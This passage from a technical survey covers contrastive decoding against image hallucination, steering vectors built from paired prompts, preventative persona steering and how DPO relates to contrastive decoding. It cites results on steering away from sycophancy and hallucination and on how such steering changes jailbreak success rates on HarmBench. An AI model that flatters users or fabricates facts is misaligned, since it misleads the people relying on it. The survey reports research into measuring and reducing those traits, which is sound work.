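They next replaced the contrast with a single number for every question. Adding 0.84 to the lead of "yes" gave 86.9% accuracy, more than any of the three methods. They chose that number on the same questions they scored, which inflates its accuracy. A fairer test replaces each method's shifts with their average. Accuracy then rose from 85.0 to 86.5% for noised images and from 85.9 to 86.4% for self-introspective decoding, and fell by 0.1 points for the misleading instruction. Only the variation between questions could reflect knowledge of the image, and it did not help. A constant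 works because most of LLaVA-1.5's mistakes on these questions are missed objects. The counts above imply 1,047 missed objects and 257 hallucinations, so almost any modest push towards "yes" will raise accuracy.

### Captions with the contrast taken out

Bendre and colleagues compared captions from the full methods with captions sampled under the plausibility constraint alone. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object not in the image, with the constraint at 0.1.

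| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Noised-image contrast and constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding and constraint | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint without contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on every model. On the two newer models, adding either contrast to the constraint made the captions worse. Ha and colleagues' comparison of three contrastive methods also used a sampled baseline, so narrower sampling may have caused some of the improvements they found.

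The last control kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. On LLaVA-1.5, the noise scored 51.4%, against 57.2% for the noised-image contrast it was matched to. Noise matched to self-introspective decoding scored 51.5%, against 51.8% for the method itself. Random noise contains no information about the picture, so it should not beat the constraint alone, which scored 53.4%. Differences of about two points in this table are therefore probably too small to interpret.

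### Scoring true objects against false ones

A method that pushes every object towards "yes" might still push the real ones harder. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which a push common to all objects cancels out. They took 2,000 COCO photographs and asked the model to pick the one object out of five that was in the image. For a photo of a backpack, the false options were a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink. People appear in 90% of COCO images that contain a backpack, a dining table fits the other objects in the scene, a zebra does not, and the sink was chosen at random. They asked each question with the options in five different orders and counted it as correct if the model chose the true object in at least three.

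The researchers read the logits of the options at the first answer position, before the constraint removed anything. Their contrastive grounding margin (CGM) is the average gap $\bar\Delta$ for the true objects minus the average gap for the false ones:

$$\text{CGM} = \bar\Delta_{\text{true}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{false}}.$$

A positive margin means that the contrast favours the truth. The subtraction changes the true object's average lead by $\alpha$ times this margin, so a larger $\alpha$ amplifies the effect without changing its direction. They also tested attentional vision calibration (AvisC), whose degraded run keeps the visual tokens that receive unusually high attention and sets the others to zero. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave these results:

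| Degraded run | Mean margin | Questions with positive margin | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Accuracy, $\alpha = 1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | | | | | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Noised image | −0.03 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Misleading instruction | 0.39 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 1.28 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
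| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

How often the margin is positive predicts whether a stronger contrast will help. The misleading instruction has a small effect that nearly always favours the true object, so tripling $\alpha$ helps. Self-introspective decoding has a larger average effect but favours the false objects on a quarter of the questions, so a stronger contrast loses more right answers than it gains. The ranking of the four methods by mean margin stayed the same on photographs from two other collections and when the researchers deleted up to 20% of the object labels.

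The direction of the effect varied between models. With InstructBLIP, the misleading instruction favoured the true object on only 42.4% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter version and 5.6% for the 13-billion one. Accuracy fell from 47.2% to 41.7% for the smaller version and from 21.8% to 12.8% for the larger. Chen and colleagues gave InstructBLIP's misleading text only to the component that extracts image features, while the language model received the normal prompt. That could explain the reversal, though the margin was mostly positive again on a smaller set of questions with several correct options. A developer would have to measure the direction for each model and task.

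### Why the two studies disagree

Bendre and colleagues compared answers to different questions, while Chen and colleagues compared objects within one question. When AvisC corrected an answer, it raised the true object's logit by 17.44 on average and the strongest false option's by 16.16. A count of suppressed words would class this as a failure, even though the true object's logit rose by 1.28 more than the false option's.

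Noised images gave no useful direction in any of the studies. Their results for self-introspective decoding differ less than their conclusions suggest. Bendre and colleagues also examined the ten most probable tokens at each step of a caption and recorded the average adjustment for real and invented objects. On LLaVA-1.5 it was +0.51 for real objects and −0.19 for invented ones, compared with +0.57 and +0.23 on Qwen2.5-VL, and +1.08 and +0.43 on InternVL3. They emphasised that the contrast usually raised both groups or lowered both, but a real object still gains on an invented one if its adjustment is higher. Their claim that the contrast has no hallucination-specific signal is well supported for noised images but too broad for self-introspective decoding.

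The accuracy figures in *CONCOR* are also weak evidence, because they come from sampling and there is no greedy baseline. If the degraded run ranked the options exactly as the full run did, only with smaller gaps, subtracting it would widen every lead the full run already had, including its correct ones. Sampled accuracy would rise and many margins would be positive, with no new information about the image. On POPE, AvisC raised correct "yes" answers and reduced false ones, but its sampled accuracy was 84.5%, below the 85.5% that Bendre and colleagues got from greedy decoding on a question set of the same design.

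A good margin also did not guarantee good captions. On AMBER, 46.4% of LLaVA-1.5's sampled descriptions contained a hallucination. AvisC, which had the best margin, raised this to 48.0%, while self-introspective decoding lowered it to 39.0% and the misleading instruction to 40.2%. Chen and colleagues suspected that the contrast changes the surrounding text, which then affects later objects. To test this, they made the model continue captions from either a neutral passage or one full of colours and adjectives, neither of which introduced new objects. The share of continuations with an invented object was 20.0% after the neutral passage and 31.7% after the descriptive one. But the model also named more objects after the descriptive passage, and the share of named objects that were invented barely changed (23.7% against 24.1%).

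Some hallucinations probably cannot be corrected by any contrast with a blind run. In *Contrast Where It Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined questions on which LLaVA-1.5 had said "yes" to an absent object, and identified the real object that the model's middle layers attended to most. Covering that object corrected 23.5% of the errors, while covering an equal area elsewhere corrected 2.2%. In those cases the model had relied on the wrong part of the image. The subtraction rewards dependence on the image, so it could strengthen such an answer.

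### Newer models

Most of these tests used LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested the noised-image and image-free contrasts on newer open models. The models named the dish in a photo (Food-101) and answered blind people's questions about their own photos (VizWiz). Neither task is a yes/no test, so a lean towards "yes" cannot explain the results. The table gives answer scores in percent.

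| Model | Food-101: ordinary | Noised image | No image | VizWiz: ordinary | Noised image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.4 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 26.3 | 24.6 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 33.9 | 38.2 | 34.9 | 19.4 | 16.4 | 19.9 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 42.7 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 29.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 17.1 | 19.1 | 17.6 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.9 | 57.0 | 53.7 | 37.5 | 35.4 | 37.5 |

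Contrast with a noised image improved dish recognition on Food-101 for four of the five models, but hurt all five on VizWiz. Contrast with no image, the method used by M3ID, changed little, partly because M3ID intervenes only when the model is unsure. The Food-101 gains are the best evidence here that contrast with a noised image can sometimes improve recognition.

Many VizWiz photos do not contain the answer, and the model should then decline. In addition to the losses on this dataset, all five models declined fewer of these questions under the noised-image contrast, and LLaVA-Mistral's share fell from 25.3% to 6.0%. Telling the model that it may abstain does not fully solve this if both runs receive the instruction. The noised run has less information, so the instruction usually makes it more inclined to abstain than the other run, and the subtraction then penalises abstention. On Food-101,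 LLaVA-Mistral made only half as many justified abstentions as under a corrected formula, and almost all the lost ones became wrong answers.

The corrected formula uses three runs. It takes the logits for the clean image with the abstention instruction and adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the clean and noised runs without the instruction. The instruction therefore keeps its full effect at any contrast strength. Zhang and colleagues scored models on Food-101 by the share of questions they either answered correctly or rightly declined. Qwen3-VL scored 55.5% with the instruction alone and 58.4% with the contrast added. Adding the contrast raised the scores of four of the five models but lowered LLaVA-Mistral's from 40.3% to 37.9%.

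## Steering vectors computed from paired prompts

Subtracting logits requires a new degraded run for every answer. With a steering vector, researchers compute the average difference in activations over a set of paired prompts once, then reuse it for every answer. One prompt in a pair may lack an image or document that the other includes, or the two may show opposite behaviours, such as flattering a user and disagreeing with one.

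### The procedure

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, a long list of numbers called the residual stream holds the model's current representation of that token, and every layer adds its own output to the list. Steering changes these numbers in four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one property and are otherwise the same.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at one chosen layer and token position.
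3. Within each pair, subtract one set of activations from the other, then average the differences over all pairs.
4. During generation, multiply the average by a strength and add it to the residual stream, usually at the same layer.

Let $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ be the two prompts of pair $i$, and let $a_L(x)$ be the recorded activations at layer $L$. With $n$ pairs, the vector and its use are

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a_L(x_i^+) - a_L(x_i^-)\right], \qquad h_L \leftarrow h_L + \lambda v,$$

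where $h_L$ is the residual stream during generation and $\lambda$ is the strength. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the model towards the property and a negative one pushes it away. What the two prompts share largely cancels in the subtraction, and averaging reduces the noise of individual pairs. The weights do not change, but the method needs access to the activations.

### From one pair to hundreds

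In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed the vector from a single pair of prompts and called the method activation addition. Adding the vector for "Love" minus "Hate" made a model continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. Another vector came from the word "weddings" minus a blank prompt, so the second prompt was the first with its content removed. At the best layer of GPT-2-XL, this vector raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. On prompts that tend to elicit abuse, activation addition lowered OPT's toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but it also made the text less fluent.

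Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, a broader set of techniques for finding and changing the directions that correspond to concepts such as honesty or emotions. According to *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), one of these techniques, linear artificial tomography, takes differences between randomly paired activations, scales each difference to length one and, instead of averaging them, keeps the direction along which they vary most.

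In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) returned to averaging, computing each steering vector as the mean difference in activations over a whole dataset of pairs. Each pair repeated a two-option question, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed the target behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activations at that letter, and during generation they added the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

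They tested seven behaviours on 50 held-out questions each. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the hallucinated answer was 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with the hallucination vector added and 0.42 with it subtracted. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) worked less well, since adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. Steering also affected free-text answers. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 rated the smaller 7-billion-parameter model's hallucination at 3.28 without steering, 3.84 with the hallucination vector added and 2.60 with it subtracted.

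A test by Panickssery and colleagues gives some reason to doubt their conclusion that steering barely affects general ability. They used questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and cut each to two options, so guessing would score 0.50. The unsteered model scored 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector, as a developer would want to do, lowered the score to 0.57, a loss of almost half the model's margin over guessing.

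### Whatever differs within the pairs enters the vector

One question in these datasets is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A is "Yes, I consent to this change" and option B is the refusal. Suppose the target behaviour is accepting such changes, and the accepting answer is always A.

In a simplified picture, the activations at the answer letter are the sum of three parts. The first comes from the question. The second is $+b$ if the letter selects the target behaviour and $-b$ if it selects the opposite. The third is $+\ell$ for the letter A and $-\ell$ for B. If A always selects the target behaviour, subtraction removes the question's part and leaves $2b + 2\ell$ for every pair. Adding this vector makes the model favour both the target behaviour and the letter A. Steering would look excellent on a test set with the same arrangement, even if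 $b$ were close to zero.

If the target behaviour is A in a fraction $f$ of the pairs, the average becomes

$$v = 2b + 2(2f-1)\,\ell.$$

Half of the letter's contribution remains at $f = 0.75$, and none remains at $f = 0.5$. But balancing the letters does not remove the contribution of the word "Yes", which may still go with acceptance in every pair. Removing the word's contribution requires questions in which the accepting answer is "No". *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) therefore randomised both the letter and, in yes/no datasets, the word.

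If only one prompt in each pair has an image, the average difference will also include other effects of adding an image, such as a longer input, and the model's response to a missing image. Balancing cannot fix this because the image is always on the same side. Pairs that ask for opposite behaviour can keep the material constant. For example, both prompts could include the same document, with one telling the model to rely on it and the other to ignore it. However, the resulting vector may then reflect the wording of the instructions.

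Control prompts can separate some of these influences. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) uses four versions of each question: with no passage (A), with the original passage (B), with a passage altered to support a different answer (C), and with a passage from another question (D). The direction A minus C combines the effect of adding a passage with the effect of that passage conflicting with the usual answer. B minus C mainly reflects which answer the passage supports, because both prompts contain one. A minus D reflects the addition of an unhelpful passage. If A minus C pointed the same way as A minus D, it would mostly reflect the presence of extra text.

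### Variation from one input to the next

A steering vector can work on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Tan and colleagues measured this on 40 datasets of two-option questions, with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They used 40% of each dataset to compute the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. For each test question, they measured the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the steerability, and it is negative when the vector pushes the model away from the target answer. If the logit difference rises from −1 to 2 over that range, for example, the steerability is 1.

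Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. Balancing the answer letters did not solve this. On some datasets the model was much easier to steer when the target answer was A, and on others when it was B. Balancing keeps the letter out of the average difference, but the model's response to the vector can still depend on which letter the target answer has.

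The datasets that steered well in one model mostly steered well in the other (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that the choice of behaviour and questions matters more than the model. Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions in the system message or the user's prompt. Datasets that steered well under the original prompt tended to steer well under the changed prompts (correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though the average effect was weaker. Transfer was somewhat better when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts, but developers usually want a vector for behaviour the model does not show.

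Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt to see whether better prompts would help. All seven had a positive effect on average, but each often had the opposite effect on individual questions, and none was clearly best. Steering was more likely to succeed when the pairs' activation differences pointed in similar directions, which they measured by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles). Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports the same relation over 36 datasets, and adds that steering is more reliable where the positive and negative activations are well separated along the vector.

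A steering vector represents its pairs better when their differences point in similar directions. Suppose every pair's difference is scaled to length one, and $\rho$ is the average cosine similarity between the differences of two different pairs. With many pairs, the average difference has a length of about $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is also the average cosine similarity between a single pair's difference and the vector. If $\rho = 0.49$, the typical pair has a similarity of 0.7 with the vector. If $\rho = 0.04$, the similarity is only 0.2, and the vector describes hardly any of the pairs it came from. Developers can compute these similarities before steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of separation also correlate with steerability across several model families.

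Increasing the steering strength does not fix the inputs that resist steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts barely responded at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 nearly always moved the logits, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failures by their geometry. In the most common kind, which made up 30 to 90% of failures depending on the group of tasks, the prompt's own activations pointed against the steering direction. The paper attributes this to the model not encoding the concept for that prompt, which would leave the vector nothing to amplify.

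### Against prompting and fine-tuning

A developer could instead prompt or fine-tune the model to produce most behaviours. Wu and colleagues compared these options for 500 concepts on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gave zero overall.

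Prompting scored 0.894, and three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741. The best method that steers with a single direction, which learns its direction by gradient descent, scored 0.543. The averaged difference scored 0.239 and linear artificial tomography 0.127. But the averaged difference was among the best methods at detecting a concept in a text, with an AUC of 0.942, so a direction can track a property very well and still work poorly for producing it.

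The training data in *AxBench* may have put the averaged difference at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the negatives were Gemma's own answers to separately sampled instructions. By the argument about letters, the vector would also contain the difference between the two writers and some of the difference between the instructions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removed both differences by having one model write both answers in every pair, in response to the same instruction. The averaged difference still did poorly, so loose pairing can't be the main reason it does poorly.

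Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 sizes and measured side effects, including those on language quality, knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt also caused more side effects overall. The table gives some results for the smaller model on 50 concepts. Figures are changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2. The last column averages results for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

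| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Averaged difference | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Learned direction, strength set per token | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The averaged difference gained about a third as much as the prompt and did more damage. In other languages, its gain stayed the same, but the loss of relevance more than doubled. The method in the last row comes from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which found that a prompt changes activations by different amounts from token to token, whereas a fixed vector applies the same strength to every token. Letting the strength vary made steering competitive with prompting on *AxBench*, but prompting stayed ahead on IFEval, a benchmark of more complex instructions.

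These comparisons use small models from 2024 and concepts that are easy to request in words. Steering could be more useful where a request doesn't work. For example, telling a model to "look carefully at the image" may not change how much it relies on its prior.

### Steering towards the image or the document

The visual form of the vector starts from the same two runs as the logit subtraction. Let $V$ be the image, $\tilde V$ a damaged copy and $X$ the text. The difference at layer $\ell$ is

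$$d^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)}(V, X) - h^{(\ell)}(\tilde V, X).$$

The steering vector is the difference between the clean and degraded runs, averaged over many images. For a green banana, that difference contains evidence for "green", and for a red bus it contains evidence for "red". These details cancel in the average, leaving whatever clean images have in common, such as a sharper or more confident visual signal. A fixed vector therefore cannot supply the colour of a particular banana. At best, it makes the network rely more on the visual evidence it already has.

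*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) argues that random damage to the image also changes the model's general writing style, so the resulting steering vector mixes hallucination with style. Its method, MESA, replaces random damage with a learned change to the visual tokens, trained to provoke hallucination while changing as little else as possible.

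*Revis* (2026) found another unwanted component. Its raw visual vector overlapped with the direction of the language prior, so adding it changed the prior's influence as well. If $p$ is the direction of the prior, the standard way to remove the overlap is

$$v^{\perp} = v - \frac{v \cdot p}{p \cdot p}\,p,$$

which leaves a vector at right angles to $p$. In its experiments the corrected vector reduced hallucination and preserved general reasoning. With uncorrected steering, performance fell quickly once the strength passed 0.5.

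Some designs change the caption as well as the image. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the positive input is a clean image with a caption listing objects that a detector found in it. The negative input is a noised image with a caption listing absent objects. The vector could reflect the noise, the false caption or both, and fewer hallucinations after steering would not show which one mattered. Two extra sets of pairs, one changing only the image and one only the caption, would separate their effects.

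Damaged images can also serve as the positive example. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (2024) masks random parts of an image many times, averages the resulting features, and steers towards this average, which it treats as a more stable version of the image. A second vector, computed with the image intact, steers the part of the model that writes the text.

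Researchers can also group activations by what the model did. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) averages the activations over tokens where the model followed the image, and subtracts the average over tokens where it followed its prior. This contrast is closer to the behaviour of interest than comparing prompts with and without the image. But models probably follow the image more often when the question is easy, so the vector may partly encode difficulty.

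*That's Deprecated!* (2025) studied language models generating code when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, for instance about a programming library. The researchers subtracted the mean activation on ordinary prompts from the mean on conflicting ones, and kept only the component along the direction that a trained classifier used to recognise conflicts. Adding or subtracting this vector moved answers towards the prompt or towards what the model had learned, but success depended heavily on the task and on which source the researchers wanted the model to follow.

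### Adding the unwanted direction during training

Steering vectors can also shape what a model learns. The main example is the persona vector, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), with one prompt calling for the trait and the other for its opposite. The target model answers the same questions under both, and the vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two groups of answers. Automation makes new vectors easy to produce, but whole answers can also differ in length, tone and vocabulary, and those differences affect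 the vector too.

A developer can subtract the persona vector during generation to suppress the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector while the model trains on data that would teach the trait, and removes it afterwards. Suppose a model has a hallucination score of 20 and the training data would raise it to 90. If the vector alone adds those 70 points, the model already fits that aspect of the data, so training puts little pressure on the weights to encode the trait. When the developer removes the vector, the score returns to about 20.

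Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this explanation in *Inoculation Adapters*. They supplied the trait through a small set of frozen extra weights instead of a vector, and the loss at the start of training was lower, as expected if the trait already accounts for part of the data. They also compared preventative steering with other methods in nine experiments where the data taught one wanted and one unwanted trait. The two best existing methods were preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts. Their own adapters did better on average, but with wide margins of error. In three tests within that set, prompts could not elicit the trait, for example because the model refused to write hate speech. Inoculation prompting did poorly in these tests, while preventative steering worked in two of the three.

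Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, measured the side effects of steering on a task where hallucination and learning are hard to separate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its original training data ended. New facts resemble fabrications to a model, since both are statements that its earlier training did not support. Training on the facts raised the model's accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level. Subtracting the vector during generation cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and also lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering left MMLU intact and kept accuracy on the new facts at 79%, a loss of 14 points that the MMLU scores did not reflect.

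They also applied it to harmless data that did not teach the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to almost zero, as expected from the simple arithmetic. If the data match a trait score of 20 and the vector pushes the model above it, training has to adjust the weights to cancel the vector, and removing the vector then leaves the model below 20. MMLU scores hardly changed.

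Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) obtained weaker suppression in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They tested three models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Training on data that exhibited a trait raised its expression to 89 to 100%. With steering at the highest strength, hallucination was still at 70 to 95% and sycophancy at 28 to 76%. The suppression could have been weaker because their data taught the trait directly, or because they steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all layers.

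MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as steering strength increased, but refusal of harmful requests changed far more. With hallucination steering, the success rate of attacks from the HarmBench test fell from 61% to 22% on Llama and from 72% to 4% on the smaller Qwen model. Much of that drop probably came from reversing an effect of training on the hallucination data, which seems to have weakened refusal. Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, it raised the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 8.2% to 11.9% but lowered compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise.

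## What preference training on degraded-input answers converges to

DPO can train the contrast between the two runs into the weights, so the model needs only one run per answer. In an ideal case, DPO converges to the same kind of distribution as contrastive decoding, with a contrast strength of $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is DPO's constant, but real training runs end far from that ideal.

### From the preference loss to contrastive decoding

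Fix one question with its full input $x$. Suppose each chosen answer $y_w$ comes from $P^+(y)$, the model's distribution of answers to the full input, and each rejected answer $y_l$ comes independently from $P^-(y)$, its distribution of answers to the degraded input. A reward function $r$ gives each answer a number, and the logistic preference loss is the average of $-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$ over all pairs.

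Now take two particular answers, $a$ and $b$. The data prefer $a$ to $b$ with frequency $P^+(a)P^-(b)$ and $b$ to $a$ with frequency $P^+(b)P^-(a)$. As Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show, the loss is lowest when the difference in reward equals the log-odds of the preference. Here that means

$$r(a) - r(b) = \log\frac{P^+(a)\,P^-(b)}{P^+(b)\,P^-(a)} = \log\frac{P^+(a)}{P^-(a)} - \log\frac{P^+(b)}{P^-(b)},$$

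so the best reward is $r(y) = \log \frac{P^+(y)}{P^-(y)} + C$ for some constant $C$.

With the photo of the green banana, the model said "green" with probability 0.5 and "yellow" with probability 0.4. Without the photo, those probabilities were 0.1 and 0.8. Out of 100 pairs, "green" is preferred to "yellow" in about 40, and the reverse is true in about 4. The log-odds of "green" being preferred are therefore $\log 10 = 2.30$, which equals the difference between the two words' log ratios, $\log 5 - \log 0.5$.

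DPO's reward is $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Setting this equal to the best reward and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{P^+(y)}{P^-(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any distributions of chosen and rejected answers. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) derives a matching formula for the ratio between two answers. If the reference is the model that wrote the chosen answers, then $\pi_{\text{ref}} = P^+$ and the policy is $P^+ (P^+/P^-)^{1/\beta}$, rescaled. This is the contrastive decoding formula with $\alpha = 1/\beta$, applied to whole answers.

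The derivation assumes unlimited data covering every possible answer, and a model that can represent any distribution. Wills and colleagues distinguish errors caused by limited capacity or limited data from a third kind, which arises when no single reward can reproduce the preferences. Drawing chosen and rejected answers independently rules out the third kind, because the log-odds are then a difference between two scores. These errors could occur if designers wrote each rejected answer to match a particular chosen one. The link to decoding also requires unfiltered chosen answers, because if designers keep only correct ones, $P^+$ is no longer the reference model's distribution.

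### The bananas at two values of β

With $\beta = 1$, the optimum is the distribution that decoding gave at $\alpha = 1$. The model answers "green" 89% of the time for the green banana and, wrongly, 77% of the time for the yellow one. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises the ratios to the tenth power. For the green banana, all answers except "green" then have a combined probability of about one in 50 million. For the yellow banana, the correct answer has a probability of about one in a billion.

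The training pairs for the yellow banana show why this happens. Out of 100 pairs, about 51 have "yellow" as both the preferred and the rejected answer, so they provide no training signal. In about 26, "green" is preferred to "yellow", and in only 3 is "yellow" preferred to "green", so the pairs that do provide a signal mostly train the model toward the wrong answer.

Pan and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.03 to 0.1, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 10 to 33, whereas the decoding experiments described earlier mostly used an $\alpha$ of 1 or less. DPO also has no plausibility constraint, so at the optimum even a very unlikely answer can become the most likely one if the degraded run makes it even less likely.

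The formula can also be turned around. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, assume that the chosen answers come from the reference model and ask which rejected answers would lead to a given target policy $\pi^*$. Their solution is

$$P^-(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

Suppose the target for the green banana is 98% "green", with 1% each for "yellow" and "brown". To reach it at $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected answers should be 40% "green", 49% "yellow" and 11% "brown". This is close to the model's normal answers, which are 50%, 40% and 10%. In the ideal case, slightly blurring the photo would be enough, and removing it would change the answers far too much.

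### Why training stops short

At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum for the green banana requires the log-odds of "green" over "yellow" to rise by $2.30/0.1 = 23$. A rise of 2.3 would be enough to reproduce the effect of decoding at $\alpha = 1$ on these two words. At that point, the loss on a pair that prefers "green" has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.58. A short run with a small learning rate may stop around there, in which case the strength of the contrast depends more on the length of the run than on $\beta$.

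Finite data create a different problem, because many datasets have only one pair per question. If "green" is preferred to "yellow" in that pair, no other pair has the reverse preference, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows. The loss therefore has no finite optimum, and the pair doesn't determine the probability of "brown". *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) likewise notes that DPO's solution is undefined when the data impose too few constraints, and that the penalty meant to keep the model near the reference then fails.

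*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often trained models give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Many leading models were 19 to 59 percentage points below what perfect optimisation would produce, and DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

### Whole answers and single tokens

Decoding rescales the probabilities after every token, while the DPO optimum rescales them once, over complete answers, so the two can differ even at the same contrast strength.

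Suppose half of a model's answers begin with "It's" and name a colour, while the other half begin with "A" and continue with "banana" or "fruit". The photo has no effect on the first word. After "It's", the probability of "green" is 0.9 with the photo and 0.1 without it, and "yellow" takes the rest. After "A", "banana" and "fruit" are equally likely with or without the photo. With $\alpha = 1$, token-by-token decoding leaves each first word at 50%, because the photo doesn't change their probabilities. When whole answers are scored instead, "It's green" scores $0.45 \times 9 = 4.05$, "It's yellow" scores almost 0, and the two answers beginning with "A" score 0.25 each. The share of answers that begin with "It's" therefore rises to 89%.

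Training can therefore favour openings that lead to statements about the image, whereas a decoder that scores only the next token cannot. The effect also accumulates with length, because an answer's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios.

### Condition contrastive alignment

Image generation has the most direct test of whether training can replace a second run. Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, worked with models that generate a picture $x$ as a sequence of tokens, given a label $c$ for what it should show. Such models normally use classifier-free guidance, which contrasts a run with the label and a run without it. The target distribution is

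$$p(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{s},$$

rescaled, where $s$ is the guidance strength. Chen and colleagues treat guidance at each token as equivalent to this formula for whole pictures, although rescaling at every token makes the two differ in general.

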